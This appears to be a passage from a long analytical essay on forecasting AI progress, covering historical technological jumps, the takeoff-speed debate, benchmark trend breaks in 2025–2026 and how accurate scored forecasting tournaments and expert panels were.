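If jumps almost never happen, it matters little when a panel's median doesn't reflect the views of two members who expect one. The largest attempt to count jumps comes from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and reports ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once.

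### Measuring a jump in years

To measure a jump, AI Impacts (2019) first decides which stretch of past data forms the trend, and whether it looks linear or exponential. It then calculates the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that stretch. It divides the new advance by this rate to get years of progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, improved suddenly in 1987. Physicists found the first example in 1911, when they discovered that mercury superconducts below 4.2 kelvin (degrees Celsius above absolute zero). By 1986 the record temperature was about 35 kelvin, an average rise of roughly 0.41 kelvin a year. A new ceramic raised it to about 93 kelvin in 1987. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the earlier rate but took only one, so the record jumped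 140 years ahead of the earlier trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. By this measure, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress in a day has not jumped. The investigation lists 88 jumps of at least ten years, but only 20 were robust, meaning that the researchers judged by eye that they clearly departed from the earlier trend.

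These are the ten events behind the robust jumps of more than a century:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
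| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

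Five more events brought robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. They include the Eiffel Tower (54 years), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (19 years), metal pellets that a rocket fired into space in 1957 (35 years) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (up to 90 years).

Some of these jumps mattered much less than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up, but the German army used it to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and nobody was competing for altitude. Grace found that trends tracking a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, had an average of 4.6 jumps, while all other trends had an average of 0.7. Penicillin, however, caused no jump in US deaths from syphilis, and nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosions cheaper.

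Forecasters could have seen at least two of the ten jumps coming. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liner in 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Aircraft then improved for 16 years before one could cross the Atlantic, by which time they were far faster than ships. A panel could have predicted the jump of 1919 by tracking the speed and range of aircraft, but would have missed it by extrapolating the speed of liners. Grace makes the same point about ballistic missiles, which have to fly extremely fast to reach another continent.

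### Why the study gives no base rate

AI Impacts found robust century-sized jumps in 12 of its 38 trends (32%), but the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. If only 1% of all technological trends contained such a jump, but people were 50 times as likely to suggest a trend that did, about a third of the suggestions would contain one. The 32% is therefore compatible with a true share of 1%.

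The average trend in the AI Impacts study had 0.001 robust century-sized jumps a year, or one every thousand years. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. By that bound, a panel forecasting 20 such measures over ten years should expect at most about 0.2 jumps of this size, so a 1% chance for each measure would not be too low. The bound itself could be too low, because the researchers studied some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

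Although rare, the robust century-sized jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in these trends. Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record superconducting temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the new ceramics were discovered, about 14 times as fast as before. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, someone who has just seen a jump should expect faster progress afterwards.

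Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 data point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and made the method famous, was only a few years ahead of a two-year-old trend.

A ten-year threshold is a poor test for AI because a measure that improves quickly needs a much larger leap to reach it. Nuclear weapons released over 2,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the best earlier explosives, which is about eleven doublings. Explosives had improved only about fourfold in the previous millennium, so that leap equaled thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. On an AI measure that doubles every four months, eleven doublings take less than four years, so an equally large leap would not count as even a moderate jump. A ten-year jump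 on that measure would be a billionfold increase.

### Whether AI progress should be smooth

This history therefore doesn't settle whether AI will jump, a dispute that began well before the current models. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that AI would transform the economy gradually at first. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI system with an enormous impact, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller impact. Many companies will be competing by then and will adopt any cheap improvement as soon as it is profitable, so a large jump would require a cheap and valuable improvement that all of them had overlooked.

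Christiano's "gradual" growth would still be far faster than anything in history. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks gradual changes can have abrupt effects. For example, the human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and similar in design, but only humans have built cities or gone to the Moon. He also uses the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off k others on average. After 1,000 generations, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original strength if k is 0.99, but grows about 21,000-fold if k is 1.01. AI systems that improve AI systems might cross a similar threshold.

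Christiano responds to the example of the brain by arguing that evolution was not selecting for technological ability, so it could leave an easy improvement unused for millions of years, whereas companies would not. Yudkowsky doubts that companies are so good at spotting what will work, and he argues that nobody can predict from steady progress on a convenient measure when a particular dangerous ability will arrive.

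AI Impacts' data contain some support for both Christiano and Yudkowsky. The many jumps in product features fit Christiano's view that large gains remain mainly where few people are looking for them, and AI companies are now looking very hard. Nuclear weapons fit Yudkowsky's view. They depended on a newly discovered physical effect with a threshold, and by the time governments understood that they were possible, it was already worth spending a fortune on them.

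Christiano also gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. That favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two, which should not change anyone's view much.

Progress inside the laboratories has since looked more like Christiano's picture. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change. That is a large speed-up but not a sudden jump. It does not refute Yudkowsky, because a reaction with k just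 below 1 also shows no explosive growth.

### How the measure creates or hides a jump

Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Suppose an AI model's chance of passing a test is p. Its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. If the log-odds rise by exactly 2 every year, the score looks like this:

| Year | Log-odds | Test score | Gain in score |
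|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% | – |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% | 4 points |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 22 points |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% | 46 points |
| 5 | 3 | 95.3% | 22 points |
| 6 | 5 | 99.3% | 4 points |

The score had been rising by 13.1 points a year up to year 3, then rose by 46.2 points in the next year. That gain would have taken 3.5 years at the earlier rate, so it is a jump of 2.5 years by AI Impacts' method with a linear trend. There is no jump when the scores are converted to log-odds.

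A test score can also hide a jump when the test has too few hard questions left to show it. If a model's score rises from 97% to 98% and then to 99.9%, the gains are 1 and 1.9 points, and neither looks remarkable. In log-odds, the gains are 0.4 and 3.0, so the second is more than seven times as large as the first.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that large language models acquired some "emergent abilities" abruptly. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero until the computing power used to train them passed a certain level, and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that more than 92% of the supposed cases on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

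The reply was right about the models, but it does not settle what matters to users or governments. A program meant to break into a computer is useless if it is only nearly correct. Wiblin notes in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that straight lines on a graph do not rule out huge jumps in practical impact. The smooth measure helps a forecaster only if somebody was already tracking it and knew what level would make the attack work.

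METR designed its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, to be easier to interpret than a test score. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates how a model's success falls as the tasks get longer. In the basic version, a model's log-odds of completing a task that takes people t minutes are α − β log₂ t, where α is the model's ability and β is how quickly difficulty grows with length. At a 50% success rate the log-odds are zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). If ability rises steadily, the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

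The formula assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model family that improved at a constant rate would therefore seem to jump when its horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall.

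### Jumps and trend breaks since 2024

The clearest recent change in AI progress is a trend break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: an index that combines many benchmarks, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index, and a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on the first three measures.

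Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in late 2024. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved about two to three times as fast. Grace often saw this combination of a step and a trend break in older technologies. But several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the step may partly result from the choice to fit two lines.

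WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, and companies had not focused on training models for those conditions. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models on the results. The acceleration may be much weaker in work that is harder to grade.

The change of pace is clearest in time horizons. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). By November 2026 it was about 110 days (3.6 months), according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

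The best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, they would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, about 13 months ahead of the old trend. The change of pace could have produced this gap without any single release accounting for most of it.

The comparison is rough because METR had moved to new, harder tasks by then. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a 2026 audit of the evidence, warns that new benchmark versions and test procedures do not always keep the same scale, so a change of test can look like a change in AI. METR's doubling times are more reliable than its individual time horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings, the doubling times changed by less than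 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Another analysis, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), explains the same history as two S-shaped curves, one for basic language models and one for reasoning. The gains from each technique are rapid at first and then taper off, so progress should level off soon unless another breakthrough arrives. The paper appeared in February, and the faster doubling reported in November suggests that progress has not yet begun to level off. The paper's general explanation may still be right, since a series of breakthroughs can look like one smooth trend if each arrives before the gains from the last taper off.

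A second trend break, in AI's ability to choose good experiments, may have begun in December 2025. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this ability and expresses the result as a "compute multiplier". The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and has doubled every 3 months since, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5 months. *TasteVal* used a Chow test, which checks whether two separate lines fit the data significantly better than one.

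The best candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known flaw in software. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

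Some critics had seen no difference between the two models. They were looking partly at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly at tests on which both models were close to the maximum score. The gap became obvious only on newer, harder tests.

It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was also a jump at finding software flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise came from more searching, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

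The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a similar leap on its tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

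Here is how the recent changes fit the categories of jump, trend break and steady trend:

| Measure | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software time horizons | Doubling time fell from about 7 months to 3.6 | Trend break |
| Epoch AI's combined index and mathematics index | One-off gain, then progress two to three times as fast | Trend break, probably with a small jump |
| WeirdML | No change of pace | Steady trend |
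| Choosing experiments (*TasteVal*) | Doubling time fell from 14 months to 3 | Trend break |
| Exploiting software flaws | Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead | Small jump, possibly the start of a trend break |
| Finding software flaws | More found, but also more spent | Unclear |

None of these jumps comes close to the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts set for older technologies. But seven months is a long time in AI. If the length of hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, a model with a seven-month lead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long.

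Analysts can also miss a trend break if they update the baseline too often. Suppose progress becomes 20% faster every six months, and they compare each half-year only with the one before. They will see only a 20% increase each time, although after four years progress is 4.3 times as fast. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common rules for deciding when AI has sped up its own development, therefore recommends measuring the baseline over a fixed period.

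Even with a fixed baseline, analysts usually need several later models to tell a jump from a trend break. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the points well. METR had attributed the same points to faster progress, and its assessment counted against a jump with no change in slope. AISI could not say whether the two models of spring 2026 were an isolated break or part of a new trend. If Mythos Preview was an isolated jump of seven months, models a year later should still be seven months ahead of the old trend, or nineteen months ahead if the pace also doubled.

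## Scored forecasts of AI test results, 2021 to 2025

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI systems would do on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 (Bounded Regret, *AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). Their first-year forecasts were far too low on the two best-known benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high-school mathematicians. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and guessing scores about 25%.

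| Benchmark | Best score known to the forecasters | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

According to the AI-forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH. Steinhardt's forecast was even lower, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected less than he did. The benchmark's creators had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and they expected substantial progress to require new algorithms. The other two benchmarks tested how well models recognized actions in videos and classified images altered to fool them. Results on these two were less surprising, and on the altered images AI did slightly worse than the forecasters expected.

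The best published score on MATH jumped from about 7% to 50.3% in the last days of June 2022, when Google announced Minerva, a language model it had trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva got that score by answering each problem many times and submitting its most common answer. When it answered each problem once, it scored 33.6%. A week before the announcement, the forecast of 13% would have looked too high. The forecasters had expected a gain of about six points in a year, and at that rate Minerva's gain would have taken about seven years. Google's researchers also tested an existing OpenAI model and got 19.1%, so part of the improvement had happened before anyone measured it.

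MMLU scores rose in stages. DeepMind's Gopher reached 60% in December 2021, and DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022. The forecasters had expected a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 24. They seriously underestimated a fast trend, but the rise was not a jump like Minerva's.

The contest's software made the misses look somewhat worse because Hypermind capped how wide a forecaster's distribution could be. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster gave a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above their 95th percentile.

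Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for July 2023. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the actual MMLU score fell at the 66th percentile of his MMLU distribution, both near the middle. This evidence covers only one person and two related questions, but it suggests that a forecaster can adjust quickly after seeing a jump.

Other experts adjusted less. In mid-2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about when AI would reach milestones such as writing an essay for a high-school history class. The researchers expected some of these to take years, but according to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months. Respondents to Grace's 2016 survey were reasonably well calibrated overall, though they expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language.

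### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, so its participants had months to consider the MATH result. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of discussion. Participants were rewarded for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

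Four of the 38 questions that the organisers could score by mid-2025 were about AI test results, and both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
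| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The scorer can read these probabilities off a curve drawn through each forecaster's percentiles, so forecasters don't have to state them. Because any exact score has almost no probability on such a curve, the natural choice is the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one.

If a forecaster's median is 60% and their 75th percentile is 70%, a normal curve through those points has a standard deviation of 10/0.674, or 14.8 points. A result of 80% is 1.35 standard deviations above the median, and the chance of a score at least that high is 8.9%. For the Olympiad, the forecaster gives percentiles for the year of the first gold, and the scorer finds the share of the curve before the actual date.

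These probabilities should average about 50% for calibrated forecasters over many benchmark questions. On MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the domain experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12.2%. On three independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would average 30% or less about one time in eight, and 12.2% or less about one time in 120. The questions are correlated, so low averages are more likely to occur by chance than those figures imply, but chance is still a much less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' average than for the experts'.

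The Olympiad figure needs more care because the event had no fixed date. If AI had not reached gold level by 2025, the question would presumably still be open and could not have counted in the forecasters' favour. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes the problem. Suppose a panel correctly gives each of 100 inventions a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and they arrive at an even pace. Halfway through the period, 25 have arrived and 75 questions are still open. A scorer who looks only at the settled questions will see 25 successes out of 25 and conclude that 50% was much too low.

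The study measured this effect on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, using 435,259 forecasts about 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events happened before their scheduled deadlines. Including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. The tournament's three benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they are better evidence than the more famous Olympiad question that forecasters underestimated AI.

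A crowd can also overestimate how well AI will do on a language benchmark. In February 2022, elifland asked Metaculus users how well AI would do on the harder QuALITY questions by January 2025 (*What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, 2022). The community forecast 80.6, and the result was 69.7. However, only 36 people took part, and the scoring differed from the tournament's.

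The tournament's other results, including the overestimates of carbon capture, also make it hard to say that experts are simply too cautious about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while domain experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. The experts were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, with experts scored only within their own fields.

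The Forecasting Research Institute found that median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but they were not more accurate than extending the current trend.

This last comparison does not show that extending past trends would have predicted AI's progress, because many of the tournament's questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which suit a simple rule. On MATH in 2021, forecasters had very few past results to extrapolate from, and the trend in those was nearly flat. Comparisons outside technology have had similar results. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) found that social scientists forecasting social change were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models, although those who used past data and simpler models did better than their colleagues.

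### A survey that came close

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers at the end of 2024 to forecast the state of AI a year later. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw a greater than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

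Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Value at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
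| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two rows have two starting values because OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model, while the survey was open. On FrontierMath, a benchmark only about a month old, o3 raised the best score from 2% to roughly 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

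The survey's near-perfect 40% is therefore less impressive than it looks, because it combines forecasts by people who did not expect o3 with forecasts by people who overreacted to it. More than half of the year's rise had already happened when the second group answered. A panel with similar members and the same questions would have missed the jump if it had finished a few weeks earlier.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the questions on the five benchmarks, AI companies' revenue and public concern, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result, close to the 80% intended. The rate was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The ranges were a fair guide to most benchmark results but not to how fast revenue would grow.

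Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

The weapons forecast was wrong partly because of how respondents read the question. Many argued that it would be hard for AI to invent a truly novel threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But under OpenAI's rule, a model could also get the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and the respondents did not expect models to do that so soon.

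The forecasters overestimated one social effect. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

### A million forecasts on other subjects

The largest study of crowd forecasts suggests that crowds are usually well calibrated. Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published it in *PNAS* in October 2026, after a preprint called *The knowability of the future*. The study used 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold). The forecasts spanned ten years and twelve subjects, with horizons from a few hours to several years. Events that the crowd gave a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, even when the forecasts were taken only a quarter of the way through the time a question was open.

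The exceptions include technology. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Israeli Scientists Tried to Answer the Question* (2026), the crowds overestimated the probability of events in technology, military conflicts and international relations, and underestimated the probability of events connected with elections.

This result counts against the idea that forecasters are generally too cautious about technology, and it fits the false alarms in the 1964 study and the tournament's errors about hydrogen. Forecasters could still underestimate AI, however. Suppose a platform gives a 10% chance to each of 1,000 technological events. Of these, 900 are product launches and similar announcements, and 5% of them (45) happen. The other 100 are AI advances, and 40% of them (40) happen. The forecasts implied 100 events and only 85 happen, so the platform slightly overestimates technological events overall, even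 though it underestimates AI advances by a factor of four.

Nor does good calibration show that a crowd can tell which advances are coming. The economist Alex Tabarrok was delighted with the result, writing in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026) that one "can't beat that". Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that a market could give every sports team a 50% chance in every match and be perfectly calibrated without revealing anything. Decker prefers the Brier score, the average squared error, because it splits into three parts. If oₖ is how often events happen when the forecast is pₖ, and o is how often they happen overall, then

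Brier score = average of (pₖ − oₖ)² − average of (oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first part measures poor calibration, and the second improves the score when forecasters separate likely events from unlikely ones. The third depends only on how common the events are.

If ten of 100 possible jumps happen, a crowd that gave each a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated. So is a crowd that gave 40% to twenty of them, of which eight happened, and 2.5% to the other eighty, of which two happened. The first part of the score is therefore zero for both crowds, but the second crowd has the better total, 0.0675 against 0.09, and only its forecasts give anyone a reason to prepare for some jumps rather than others. Decker found that the markets also did well by this stricter standard, beating the simple alternatives he tried on every subject except sport, where the alternative was the betting odds.

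The crowds in these studies differ from a panel of experts answering once about events years away. Traders can correct a price every day until the outcome is known, whereas a panel that has finished its last round cannot revise its answer when a model like Minerva or o3 appears, unless the organisers ask again.

### What explains the low forecasts

One explanation is that forecasters start from an old score and do not move far enough from it. The revenue question allows a rough test, because the survey's starting point of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. By December, the three companies' combined rate was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the December figure. The old starting point therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

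On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents also reasoned from the older score of 55%, yet the median forecast was too high. Old scores made some misses larger, but they cannot be the general cause of the misses.

Forecasters also neglected trends, and the best evidence for this concerns money. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs with Epoch AI's estimates:

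| Source | Growth per year | Multiplied over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 1.6 to 2.3 times |
| Experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 1.6 to 4.2 times |
| Epoch AI | 34% to 91.4% | 10 to 180 times |

Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the lower end of that range was out of date within months. Forecasters who expected spending to grow so slowly had good reason to expect slow progress on benchmarks too.

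Discussion made this forecast worse. A reader who checked the tournament's full report commented under the post that the experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after talking, while the superforecasters raised theirs by less. The experts' first forecasts were also too low, but they were closer to the actual result. Unlike Dalkey's students, whose groups converged when guessing almanac figures, the experts knew more about the subject than the people they moved towards, and the question mattered for every other AI forecast in the tournament.

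The choice of panel clearly makes some difference, since domain experts gave the four AI results two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. But expecting AI to advance quickly does not seem to explain why the AI Digest's respondents did well. Those who expected machines to outperform workers by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance.

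The survey also asked about only the next year, whereas the tournament's forecasts looked almost three years ahead. If a score doubles every year and a forecaster expects it to grow by half each year, the forecast is 25% too low after one year and 58% too low after three. The survey's shorter horizon may explain a large part of its apparent superiority.

Recent knowledge of AI doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and published new forecasts in mid-January 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra writes that by early March, the forecast of the time horizon AI would reach in 2026 looked clearly too conservative.

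The S-shape of test scores explains little of the forecasting error. Measuring scores in log-odds removes most of that shape, but MATH still improved 3.8 times as much as the 2021 forecasters expected, compared with seven times in percentage points. MMLU and Cybench both improved about 1.9 times as much as forecast in log-odds, which is no smaller a miss than in percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the S-shape led some respondents to forecast too much progress, because they thought the score was on the steep part of the curve and would soon pass 85%.

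### Which misses were jumps

Minerva's result on MATH is the clearest jump that a scored AI forecast has missed. Earlier scores were flat, one model accounted for almost the whole gain, and forecasters had given the result almost no chance. Only someone who expected a new way of training or questioning language models could have predicted it, and the range Hypermind allowed left little room for that. Early respondents to the AI Digest survey missed a similar leap on FrontierMath. The size of that leap can't be calculated in years of progress, because the benchmark was too new to have a trend.

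The 2021 forecasts for MMLU were too low because forecasters extrapolated progress too slowly. The same mistake probably explains most of the tournament's errors about benchmarks. Minerva's results had shown before the tournament was half over that scores could rise very fast, but the forecasters still expected spending on training to grow by about 10% a year. They would have avoided much of the error if they had understood existing growth rates better, even without foreseeing a breakthrough.

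The Olympiad is harder to classify. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems finished one point short of a gold medal, so the last step to gold in 2025 was small. Most of the progress since 2022 came before that step, and a contest held once a year cannot show whether that progress came in one leap or several.

Revenue grew faster than the two- or threefold yearly rates that many respondents extrapolated. At threefold growth, the same increase would have taken about 17 months, so the companies finished the year about five months ahead of that trend. Cybench scores rose about twice as fast as the median forecaster expected, and Epoch AI's reading of the respondents' reasons suggests that they extrapolated too slowly here too. Many had not extrapolated from existing scores at all, and some assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

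## What an expert panel expected before the AI advances of 2026

By mid-2025, AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad, so they had good reason to expect faster progress. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveyed a large group of them. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by the end of 2027. An AI system solved one in September 2026, and a mathematician working with AI proved another in November.

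### Who answers, and how

To recruit experts, LEAP's organisers compiled lists of about 4,000 computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers. Their sources included citation counts, the top-rated papers at leading conferences and *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers so that participants resembled the people the organisers had set out to recruit, and found that this did not change the main results.

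The organisers send out a new survey every month and plan to continue for at least three years. Each question comes with background information, any past figures, and the rule for deciding the outcome. Members can compare their forecasts with other people's once the results come out, but they don't revise them in quick rounds as in a Delphi study. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster 90 minutes, so their answers probably reflect more thought than those given in Sackman's 19 seconds a question.

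The published results include medians, often with quartiles, for experts, superforecasters and the public, and a summary of members' written reasons. In the first three surveys, the four kinds of expert gave much the same answers. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public usually expected even less.

### Two sets of reasons

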